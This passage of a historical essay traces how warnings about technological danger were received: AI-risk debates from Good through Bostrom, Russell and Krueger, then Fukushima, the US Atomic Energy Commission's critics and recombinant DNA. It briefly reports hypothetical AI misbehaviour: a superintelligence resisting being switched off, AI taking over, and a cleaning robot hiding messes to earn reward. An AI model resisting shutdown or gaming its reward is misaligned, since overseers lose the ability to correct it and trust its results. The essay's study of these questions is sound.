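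In a later paper, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. The ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

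The researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that in 1962 I. J. Good guessed an intelligence explosion would happen in 1978. By 1970, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine had been built by any of these dates.

The missed dates don't refute the argument, which describes what would follow if someone built such a machine, whenever that happened. But they did give a computer scientist in 2005 a legitimate reason to discount the next person who announced that the machine was coming. Meanwhile, the subject stayed largely with novelists. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, suggested in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the singularity's impact.

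### What the funding collapses taught

Like Good, two of the founders of AI made optimistic predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser thinks that later writers exaggerate how common such views were. A notorious 1970 article in Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 42 per cent thought that human-level machines were more than fifty years away.

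Funding still depended partly on researchers' promises. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Around 1973 the Pentagon's research agency cut its spending on AI, and the British government used a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill to justify ending support at all but two universities. Historians disagree about how severe this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counted 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

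Discussion of human-level AI declined more clearly than funding did. Muehlhauser found that few experts seemed to discuss it even as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. A collection of published forecasts he examined includes only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, though he warns that its compilers may have missed others.

Most researchers who stopped predicting human-level AI had probably changed their minds rather than censored themselves. They had tried to build general intelligence, found it far harder than they expected, and turned to narrower programs that worked.

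But AI researchers also worried about how they looked. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability, and "therefore on the border of crackpottery". At a 1984 panel, during a boom in commercial AI, he warned colleagues that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI Winter", which he said they should prevent "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

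That was good advice about sales talk, but it would also have made warnings harder to give. Anyone who warns that human-level machines could be dangerous must first claim that people could build them, and that claim had embarrassed the field. In 1985, a funder might have seen little difference between a researcher who feared such machines and one who promised them. This is an inference, since McDermott's remarks are about promises, and showing that anyone held back a warning for this reason would take private letters or recollections.

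AI researchers had been just as unwelcoming to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* argued that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser found that they hardly answered the report, and often misrepresented it when they did. He judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, although he had expected little from a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. Some histories of AI say instead that Dreyfus argued badly and deserved to be ignored.

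### The "lunatic fringe" and the 2009 panel

By the 2000s the idea of human-level AI had few defenders. The subtitle of *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 essay in Skeptic magazine by the computer scientist Peter Kassan, called the quest for artificial intelligence futile. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was among those who disagreed. He helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of things a human mind can. Hannah Fry, the host of a Google DeepMind podcast, said on the show that Legg had been talking about AGI since it was, in his words, "the lunatic fringe".

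That phrase is weak evidence, because it is a recollection by someone whose career has since made the old attitude look foolish, and it concerns the belief that AGI was possible, not the belief that it was dangerous. Still, thinking AGI dangerous requires first thinking it possible, and few people would have wanted to warn about the danger if saying AGI was possible already made them sound like a lunatic. The change since then is easier to document. When TIME profiled Legg, an internal DeepMind group for people interested in AGI had around 600 members, about a quarter of the company's employees.

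In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, held a panel on the long-term future of AI, partly to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The members reviewed earlier writing on Good's intelligence explosion and on rules for governing the behaviour of autonomous systems. According to the panel's conclusion, which Yampolskiy quotes, they were sceptical overall about the explosion and about any large-scale loss of control.

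The society had at least convened a panel on the subject, so it was not treating it as taboo. But the quoted conclusion describes the panel as sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", although the term "intelligence explosion" came from a mathematician and the best-known early warning about control came from an MIT professor writing in Science. Whether or not the panel intended it, anyone who learned about the debate from that sentence would think that scientists were on one side and storytellers on the other. The passage also gives no reasons for the panel's scepticism, so a reader who disagreed had nothing to answer.

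### Russell, Bostrom and a laboratory in Montreal

In 2013 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began to speak publicly about the danger of AI, which made it harder to claim that only outsiders worried. In April 2014 he joined the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, among others, in an article arguing that the long-term impact of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all.

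A few months later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine might become far more intelligent than people, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. The book sold remarkably well for a dry work of philosophy, and newspapers spread a simplified version of its argument.

David Krueger, who later initiated the 2023 public statement on extinction risk, watched the reaction from one of the world's leading centres for deep learning, the approach behind today's AI. His memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, is one participant's view, written after much of the field had moved towards his position. He also initially misdated Russell's public warnings to about the time of Bostrom's book, an error he later corrected.

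Krueger had joined the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013, already worried about human extinction. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to machines replacing people, or had not thought about it. He says that mostly they had not thought about it. If he was right, few of his colleagues were hiding private doubts, and the models of silence in the previous section apply poorly to that laboratory. Krueger was the exception, and he kept a low profile at first, partly because he was still learning to program and partly because he wasn't sure how people would react.

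Over drinks, one of Krueger's labmates asked what would happen after AI became superhuman. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a system might want to colonise space and would turn the planet into something more useful to it, but he thinks he convinced nobody. His labmates may have been ridiculing the worry, or the way he put it may only have startled them.

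The argument became more serious after *Superintelligence* appeared. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Canadian radio. He sent the interview to the laboratory's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter on AI research priorities by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the "alarmists", though not entirely, and that the field needed to refocus its research on the risks. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

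Krueger recalls Bengio saying that people worried because they "read too much science fiction". That would explain the worry without showing that it was unfounded. Krueger also recalls Bengio arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. This argument bears on whether size is enough to produce intelligence, although Bostrom's case did not rest on size alone. Krueger considers the sceptics' arguments poor in general, but the whale argument is what he remembers most vividly from those weeks, and people tend to remember an opponent's weakest point.

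At first, Krueger says, virtually everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him openly, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. Yet a senior scientist also wrote eleven replies in an argument with him when he was a master's student, and he went on to a doctorate and a career in the field. The mockery could have had more effect on people who gave up the subject early, but they are unlikely to have written about the experience.

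Krueger also remembers that researchers around him dismissed Russell as a researcher in "GOFAI", or "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that machine learning had displaced, since they could hardly call a textbook author an outsider to AI. This fits Gieryn's expectation that specialties within a science would use boundary-work against one another. Bostrom was easier to dismiss because critics could call his book philosophy, much as an earlier generation had done with Dreyfus's work.

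Self-interest may also have played a part. Deep learning had been unfashionable for years and was just beginning to succeed, and Krueger suspects that its leaders did not want to consider that its success might be bad news. Yampolskiy reports that when two researchers wrote about how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior colleagues contacted them, worried that the publication could hurt funding for AI research. Such a motive is a reason to examine the sceptics' arguments more closely, but it doesn't refute them.

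### Too far off to work on

The sceptics' main argument was that human-level AI was too distant for anyone to do useful work on its dangers. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave the best-known version in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People repeated the line because it was funny, but it also contains a real argument. Mars might one day be overcrowded, but someone who tried to solve the problem now would know nothing about the settlers, their machines or their laws. Likewise, nobody in 2015 knew how a human-level AI would work, so safety researchers risked solving problems that the real system would not have. They could instead have been fixing faults in existing AI systems.

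The history of the field supported Ng. Forecasters had been wrong for sixty years, usually by predicting progress too early. Around 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point without mocking anyone. He wrote that researchers had been neither lazy nor dull and that human-level intelligence was simply "a very hard goal".

Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic, had a different objection, which Yampolskiy also quotes. He said that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events and fail if any one of them doesn't happen. If five events each have an independent 70 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 17 per cent. This argument is a useful check on a vivid story, but 17 per cent would still be alarming for a catastrophe. The total chance is also higher if several different chains could lead to the same outcome.

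In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell answered the argument that it was too early to worry about AI risk. He pointed out that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting forty-nine years to respond. He thought Ng's comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars left out what the field was trying to do. Companies and governments were spending heavily to create human-level AI, so a closer parallel would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

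This reply weakens Ng's argument but does not refute it. If human-level AI is fifty years away and making it safe takes ten, waiting is sensible, but if making it safe takes sixty, the work is already late. Nobody in 2015 knew either number. Russell's argument also assumes that early work would be useful. That is easy to believe for an asteroid, whose path and mass can be measured decades ahead, but harder to believe for AI, because nobody could know the design of a future system that far ahead.

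The judgement about timing now looks wrong. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg gives even odds that, by 2028, an artificial agent will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects AI that covers the full range of human cognition three to six years after that. Legg has been an optimist about AGI for decades and works for a company that is trying to build it. Even so, Mars is no longer a reasonable comparison for how distant AGI is.

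Some of this was visible at the time. In late 2012 Krueger watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, whose team had just won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In one afternoon, Krueger cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from about a century to a couple of decades. Others saw the same result and kept to longer estimates. That was reasonable, since earlier excitement had often come to nothing, but being certain of those estimates was harder to justify.

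Ng's other claim, that early work would be wasted, is less clearly wrong. Researchers in 2015 could not experiment on anything like the systems of 2026, so some of their work was bound to be guesswork. The fact that advanced AI came early does not show that it will be catastrophic, but it removes one reason for not investigating the question Wiener and Russell raised, which is still open.

### The Luddite award and partial respectability

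In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. The foundation's president named Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among those responsible. The foundation argued that frightening people about AI would slow a technology that could raise productivity and wages. That argument addresses the effects of the warnings, not whether they were true. The prize's name was the same kind of label as Summers's "slightly Luddite" at Jackson Hole, and it was an odd one for Musk, who had just helped found OpenAI, a laboratory set up to build advanced AI.

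The award was a public joke by lobbyists for innovation, and there is little sign that it influenced AI researchers. A technical paper published that June probably mattered more to them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, discussed accidents in machine-learning systems and hardly mentioned extinction. In its main example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because it was rewarded for seeing no mess. These were versions of the problem in Wiener's bottle factory that a graduate student could study by experiment.

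In Krueger's view, the paper and the first AI safety workshop at a major machine-learning conference made the subject more legitimate. Bengio, who had called the worry nonsense, had come to accept that a few people should think about it while most worked on more pressing problems. In a partial parallel, scientists in Edinburgh had eventually taken some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology without admitting Combe to their ranks. AI researchers accepted the people as well as the technical problems, but many still distanced themselves from the claim that had first motivated some of those people.

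When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he would tell them he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that sounded cool and describe their own work, on computer vision for example. If he asked whether they worried about the danger, they said they didn't really think about it. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing his beliefs. They may have been, or they may have had no view on the danger and been as polite to him as they were to anyone in a different field.

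## Safety promises and punished dissent in nuclear power

Unlike most of the researchers who changed the subject when Krueger mentioned extinction, governments and companies in nuclear power had promised that their technology was safe, often to people living near the reactors. Anyone who then planned for an accident seemed to be contradicting them. A town that has been told for years that its reactor cannot fail will want to know why it needs an evacuation plan. A court may ask why a company that called its plant safe has agreed to strengthen it. Officials can avoid both questions by not preparing for accidents, and an engineer who keeps proposing such preparations becomes a nuisance even to colleagues who think the proposals are sound.

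In 2006, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body, began updating its emergency guidelines to meet new international standards, but it hesitated to complete the changes. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), produced by a parliamentary inquiry, attributes the hesitation to fear of the public's reaction. Residents had been told repeatedly that nuclear power was safe, and the safety commission feared that extra protective measures would worry them and give them arguments against a project to use plutonium fuel. It was still reviewing the guidelines when the Fukushima accident began in March 2011. Hospitals and nursing homes within 20 kilometres of the plant then struggled to find transport and beds, and 60 patients died that month from complications of the evacuation.

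### How Japan's regulator avoided the subject

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and cooling it depends heavily on electricity, so losing all power is one of the worst things that can happen to a nuclear plant. According to the parliamentary inquiry, Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, told operators that they need not consider such a blackout because it was improbable and other safeguards were in place. The agency then asked the operators to write a report justifying this. It failed to answer several requests for evidence of the exchange, and the inquiry had to use its legal powers to get it.

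Although a regulator can reasonably decide that an event is too unlikely to plan for, this one decided before it asked for the reasons, and it sought them from the companies that would save money if the decision stood.

The inquiry also found that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, fought new safety rules because they would disrupt its operations and weaken its position in possible lawsuits. If a rule required changes to existing reactors, opponents of nuclear power could cite it as evidence that the reactors had been unsafe. The regulators had also committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe, and their agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The inquiry called this regulatory capture, meaning that the industry had gained so much influence over its regulator that oversight had effectively stopped.

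TEPCO's managers held meetings about risk, but the risks they listed, such as losing the public's trust and having to run the reactors less, never included a severe accident. The company explained the omission by saying that the department at the plant was responsible for nuclear safety.

TEPCO and the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power at Fukushima Daiichi. The agency did not order a remedy, tell the public or keep records of the matter, so outsiders had no way to object. TEPCO also had until June 2009 to check the plant against new earthquake guidelines. It moved the deadline to January 2016 without consulting anyone outside the company, and by March 2011 it had added none of the required reinforcements to Units 1 to 3. On 11 March an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the resulting tsunami flooded the emergency generators.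 The fuel in those three reactors overheated, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

### A tsunami estimate inside TEPCO

People can know that a big enough tsunami would cut the power without expecting one. TEPCO's own engineers had come close to anticipating a wave as large as the one that struck, although the company said afterwards that nobody could have. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, part of a private commission's review ten years after the accident, uses court testimony to trace what happened to the engineers' estimate.

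In 2002 a government research body concluded that a magnitude-8 tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's civil engineers adopted this view, and in the spring of 2008 a contractor calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood 10 metres above sea level. The engineers began to study breakwaters and sea walls.

That July Sakae Muto, the second most senior executive in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for more research and to keep the old assumptions until it was finished. Makoto Takao, one of the civil engineers, testified that he "lost heart". Toshiaki Sakai, who managed the group, thought Muto was buying time. A year later the group proposed a team from several departments to work on countermeasures. When Sakai raised the tsunami problem, another manager asked whether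 he could really expect busy manufacturers to work on it before anyone knew the water level. The level was unknown only because Muto had asked for more research, but Sakai had to agree.

This looks like a taboo in some ways. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the deputy head of the department, told prosecutors that he had felt very uncomfortable with the 15.7-metre figure, and admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. But there is no sign that anyone punished Takao, and Okuyama mostly blames the gap between specialists. Reactor engineers held the important jobs and knew little about tsunamis, while the civil engineers knew little about reactors and rarely met senior managers. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could talk to their superiors in the smoking room.

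The industry's safety promise can't be the whole explanation either, because another nuclear company acted. Between December 2008 and September 2009, the operator of the Tokai Daini plant spent about 33 million yen (a few hundred thousand dollars) installing protection such as waterproof doors.

The promise seems to have had more influence on what TEPCO did next. On 3 March 2011, eight days before the tsunami, its engineers met education ministry officials who were drafting a new edition of the government's earthquake assessment. The draft said that huge tsunamis had struck the coast repeatedly, as far south as central Fukushima. The engineers said they did not mean to deny the science, but asked for wording that people could not misuse. A revised draft on 8 March added that there was too little data to tell whether such earthquakes had recurred.

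That addition may well have been accurate, but TEPCO had asked for a change because of how readers might use the sentence. The public record could become more reassuring without anyone holding a false belief, an effect that resembles Kuran's knowledge falsification.

### The safety myth and its successor

Before 2011, Japanese officials believed that severe nuclear accidents would not happen in Japan, a belief known as the safety myth. In February 2012, a private commission of prominent citizens defined the myth as a social taboo on the risk of nuclear disaster, with the interests of the "nuclear village" beneath it. The nuclear village was the politicians, officials, companies and engineers who promoted nuclear power. Suzuki quotes this definition in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the conclusion of the ten-year review.

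*Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares four inquiries into the accident. It reports that the private commission traced the safety myth to the 1950s, when the government began promoting nuclear power as a "dream energy". Promoters later dismissed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as irrelevant to Japan because they considered Japanese technology superior. They also avoided evacuation drills for fear of making people anxious, which could have made it harder to find towns willing to host reactors.

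The other inquiries gave the myth less weight. The cabinet's inquiry mentioned it but did not explain how it arose. Parliament's inquiry never used the term and focused on collusion between the companies and their regulators. TEPCO's own inquiry largely defended the company. After a public outcry, TEPCO retreated from many of the inquiry's conclusions, but it kept telling courts that its tsunami precautions had been appropriate. Whether officials acted from belief or from interest matters for prevention. If they sincerely thought an accident impossible, better information might have changed their minds, but the agency and TEPCO already had the information about tsunamis and power.

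After the accident, Japan set up a more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, with rules often described as the strictest in the world. Suzuki argues that these rules have produced a second safety myth. He compares them to homework that the authority sets and the operator completes. Everyone takes the passing grade as proof of safety, so nobody prepares for an accident that the authority failed to imagine. Local governments, for example, pass by submitting an evacuation plan, even though a real accident may not unfold as the plan assumes. At its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, TEPCO keeps 42 fire engines, which one of its executives called "extremely irrational". Okuyama found them parked together in two places, although Fukushima had shown the danger of keeping similar equipment where one event can disable all of it.

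The two myths are less alike than Suzuki's phrase suggests. He acknowledges that the new rules assume a severe accident is possible, which the old myth denied. Some of his evidence comes from power company executives, who would benefit from lighter rules, and from a former American regulator who thinks the authority is "killing the industry". But he identifies a new kind of silence. The authority's first chairman insisted on meeting operators in public to avoid suspicion of private deals. A company that publicly calls a safety rule useless will sound as if it cares more about money than lives, so a useless rule may survive unchallenged.

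Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. Okuyama doubts that these habits are uniquely Japanese, since many large organisations in Europe, the United States and China have them too. The history of American nuclear power supports this view.

### Gofman and Tamplin's cancer estimates

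The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was legally required to both promote and regulate nuclear power. It also funded the Livermore laboratory in California, where John Gofman, a chemist and physician, ran a programme on radiation and health. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of its research groups. Walker (1992) tells their story in *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the AEC's successor agency. He says the agency left him free to reach his own conclusions.

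In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from nuclear tests had killed about 375,000 infants. Tamplin judged this figure at least a hundred times too high, but he still estimated that fallout had caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and up to 8,000 deaths before birth. John Totter, who headed the AEC's biology and medicine division, praised the rebuttal and suggested that Tamplin send his own estimates separately to a technical journal. Totter thought the estimates were wrong, and expert referees might have caught a mistake, but most readers would then have seen only the reassuring rebuttal. Tamplin refused, and the AEC did not try to stop him from publishing both the rebuttal and the estimates.

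That autumn Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. Federal rules allowed the average member of the public to receive 0.17 rads (a unit of absorbed dose) of radiation a year. They calculated that this dose, received by every American throughout life, would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They based the estimate on people exposed to high doses and assumed that the harm per rad was the same at low ones. They said that actual exposure was far below the limit, and asked the government to lower the limit at least tenfold. They later raised their estimate to 32,000 cases a year and called for a limit of zero.

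AEC staff objected that small doses spread over many years appeared to do less damage than the same total dose received at once. They also pointed out that the limit applied at the boundary of a plant, so the whole country could not receive that much radiation. Commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that all the nuclear plants running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer a year.

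Thompson's figure and the figure of 17,000 are compatible, because Thompson estimated what the plants would actually release, while Gofman and Tamplin calculated what the rules would permit. If releases were as low as Thompson thought, the government could have tightened the limit at little cost. The AEC's regulatory staff had privately proposed a reduction even larger than tenfold. The commissioners eventually approved it, but the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC blocked it. In March 1970 the AEC proposed a weaker change, requiring plants to keep releases "as low as practicable".

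### How the AEC and the laboratory treated them

The commissioners considered requiring employees of AEC laboratories to clear public statements with the commission. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman, who had once taught Gofman, argued strongly against this, and the commissioners agreed to let other scientists criticise Gofman and Tamplin instead. A manager at Livermore nonetheless pressed Tamplin to change a conference paper, especially a section that called for a halt to building new reactors. Walker considers this censorship indefensible. He also thinks Gofman and Tamplin exaggerated when they said it had left little but "the prepositions and conjunctions", because the paper Tamplin delivered was still forceful.

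Many scientists with no obvious reason to protect the AEC thought the estimates were wrong. *Science* reported in February 1970 that most of the pair's assumptions could not be proved or disproved, but that their peers generally thought at least some were mistaken. Gofman answered critics with insults. He told Charles Mays, a physicist who had sharply criticised the AEC over fallout, that he must be "idiotic". About a week after the congressional committee blocked the AEC's attempt to tighten the limit, Gofman said there was "not a shred of honesty" in any AEC official. He believed he was being silenced, but with these remarks he was trying to stigmatise his opponents.

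Livermore's director eventually told Gofman to stop sending "libelous letters" or leave. AEC staff wrote a paper on the advantages and disadvantages of taking "definitive action" against the two men. One advantage was that the men could no longer speak as AEC scientists. The disadvantages included criticism from Congress and the press and a loss of credibility among academics.

Gofman and Tamplin said that the laboratory took away most of Tamplin's staff, and that Gofman left in 1973 after losing the funding for his research on chromosomes and cancer. A laboratory may also shrink a group because its funds are falling or the group's work is poor, so the cuts alone don't prove retaliation. The staff paper makes retaliation more plausible because it shows that the AEC was considering it.

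The government had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. In November 1972 the academy's committee estimated that if everyone received the permitted dose, between 3,000 and 15,000 people a year would die of cancer as a result. The most likely figure was about 6,000, roughly a third of Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate and a fifth of their second, but they had counted cases rather than deaths, so the real gap was smaller. The committee thought their numbers were too large but agreed with their original complaint about the rules, judging the limit unnecessarily high. In 1990 the academy raised its own estimates of radiation risk considerably.

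### Martin's definition of suppression

In *Nuclear suppression*, the Australian social scientist Martin (1986) collected similar cases from several countries. His definition of suppression has two parts. Someone must first threaten a powerful group's practices or legitimacy, for example by giving a speech or starting a research programme. The group, or someone acting in its interests, must then attack that person or try to prevent free speech or inquiry.

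His main case is Dhirendra Sharma, a science policy researcher at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi. In mid-1983 Sharma published *India's Nuclear Estate*, which accused the country's nuclear establishment of secrecy, mismanagement and corruption. One night that December a messenger brought an order transferring him to the School of Languages. The university's rules required it to consult him first, and it never gave a reason. Sharma was about to become the most senior member of his research centre, and probably its head.

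But he had also angered the administration by defending students during disturbances that May. Martin replies that the university did not punish other staff who had done the same. But Martin adds that those colleagues had more support in their departments, which could explain the difference even if nuclear power played no part.

Other cases on Martin's list vary in strength:

| Person | What the employer did | Reason given | Another possible explanation |
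|---|---|---|---|
| Trevor Brown, British nuclear scientist who criticised a research site on the BBC | Reprimanded him and threatened a transfer | "Public expression of views on official matters" | A rule against all unauthorised statements, whatever their content |
| Ross Hesketh, British physicist who said civil plutonium had gone to the US military | Ordered a transfer, then dismissed him | He refused the transfer | A genuine dispute over his work |
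| Jens Scheer, anti-nuclear physics professor in Bremen | Tried for years to dismiss him | Membership of a communist party | West Germany's wider exclusion of radicals from public jobs |
| Mark Diesendorf, Australian wind-power researcher and anti-nuclear campaigner | Made him redundant after he declined to move city | His post was moving | The employer was closing all its wind research |

Martin concedes that some of his cases may have other explanations, and that there is no hard evidence of a political motive in Diesendorf's. He argues that the common pattern makes suppression more likely overall. But he chose the cases because they fitted the pattern, so finding it in them proves little. Suppose an industry moves or dismisses 3 per cent of its scientists and engineers each year for ordinary reasons. If 200 of them are public critics, about six critics a year, or thirty in five years,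 will lose their posts even if nobody wants to punish them.

To rule this out, we would need to know how often critics lost their posts compared with similar colleagues who said nothing or publicly praised nuclear power. Martin doesn't have those figures. His list could also understate the problem, because it leaves out everyone who kept quiet after seeing what happened to someone else. He believes most academics never find out whether speaking up would harm them, because they never try it.

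The employer's motive is also hard to establish. Martin says that employers seldom admit to punishing dissent and almost always give a respectable reason, such as poor performance. That is probably true, but it means that a respectable reason is little evidence against his theory, even though some employees really do perform badly. Brown's case is stronger than most because his employer said it was reprimanding him for speaking publicly. The Australian Atomic Energy Commission was also open about its motive in 1970, when it withdrew permission for two of its officials to address a society of scientists. Its chairman said he would not help an organisation with the society's political philosophy. Claims that AI companies have punished employees for speaking out need the same checks.

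### The emergency-cooling hearings

In 1972 the AEC held public hearings on reactor safety, where lawyers could question its staff and contractors about what they had written and why. The issue was the emergency cooling system, which is supposed to flood a reactor with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. In late 1970 AEC researchers in Idaho had tested a small model, and steam had swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too unlike a real reactor to show that real systems would fail. But the AEC relied on computer programs to predict that real systems would work, and those programs had incorrectly predicted how the model would behave.

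The AEC issued temporary safety standards in June 1971. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the critics, notes that every reactor running or awaiting a licence could meet them. That same month the AEC cancelled experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, soon after they had begun to show fuel rods swelling and bursting at temperatures the standards allowed.

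Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for an AEC contractor, testified that the AEC had made his laboratory remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests implied for emergency cooling. Milton Shaw, the AEC official in charge, accepted the word "censoring" but said that reports should contain facts and avoid speculation. That is a reasonable editorial rule, but Haire testified that Shaw's deputy had given him a different reason, that the AEC wanted to avoid spending time on the public's questions about nuclear safety.

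Haire later lost his post and moved to "program development". The AEC's side denied that this was a reprisal, but the president of his company had warned that anyone whose comments damaged relations with the AEC might not keep the same position. Morris Rosen, an AEC official who had criticised the standards in an internal memo, had already moved to an advisory role, which he said he had to regard as a promotion. The AEC's lawyers accidentally gave the other side a document called "Hints At Being a Witness", which included the advice "Never disagree with established policy."

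The AEC was divided on this. James Schlesinger, its chairman by then, asked the director of Oak Ridge to make sure his staff gave their views without reservation. One staff member who testified was P. L. Rittenhouse, a metallurgist whose experiments the AEC had cancelled. His written testimony was bland, but under questioning he criticised the standards and said many colleagues shared his doubts. When a lawyer asked him to support this, he took out a list and read twenty-eight names into the record.

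## Fear of regulation in biotechnology

Rittenhouse's colleagues doubted the standards of the agency their jobs depended on. But scientists can discourage talk of danger even when no employer threatens them, because they expect outsiders to respond by banning the research. Some keep quiet because people they distrust have taken up the same warning. Both happened in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Leading scientists raised the alarm themselves, and some later regretted it.

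### The biologists who warned about their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the bacterium might spread cancer through the population. In Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute, Mertz recalls Berg asking who this "kook" was. Berg nonetheless considered the objection, consulted friends and colleagues, and dropped the experiment because he could not rule out a risk to people who had never agreed to take it.

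Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made splicing much easier. Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials, and he found that some had not thought about the hazards at all. In July 1974 he and ten others, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that might produce bacteria that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or carried cancer genes. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky's remark that the signatories read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Their prominence made it hard to say that only outsiders were worried.

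Scientists reacted differently to Jonathan Beckwith in 1969. Beckwith, a 33-year-old Harvard researcher whose team had just isolated a single gene, called a press conference with a colleague to warn that people could misuse such work. Other scientists sent angry letters to *Science* or found the event funny. Beckwith had less standing than Berg's group, but he was also warning about eugenics and weapons, which no laboratory precaution could prevent, so the two reactions are hard to compare directly.

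Accounts differ on whether the 1974 pause held. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed it. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at the California Institute of Technology at the time, said in a 1991 oral history that results presented the winter after the pause began showed there had been no real moratorium. Both accounts may be right, because the letter had asked researchers to put off only certain experiments, and his example, work with random pieces of fruit-fly DNA, may not have been among them.

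In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the recombinant DNA experiments that had been paused. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. James Watson had supported the pause but now wanted it lifted with or without rules, since nobody could measure the risks. On the third evening a group of lawyers told the scientists that an accident could bring multimillion-dollar lawsuits, and that society should decide which risks were acceptable. The organisers stayed up writing rules that demanded stricter containment for riskier experiments. Nearly everyone approved them the next morning, though Watson and Stanley Cohen voted against them.

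At Asilomar, scientists' fear of outside control made them more cautious, because they hoped that setting their own rules would keep legislators from intervening. When legislators tried to regulate the research anyway, the same fear gave scientists a reason to downplay the danger.

### When the politicians arrived

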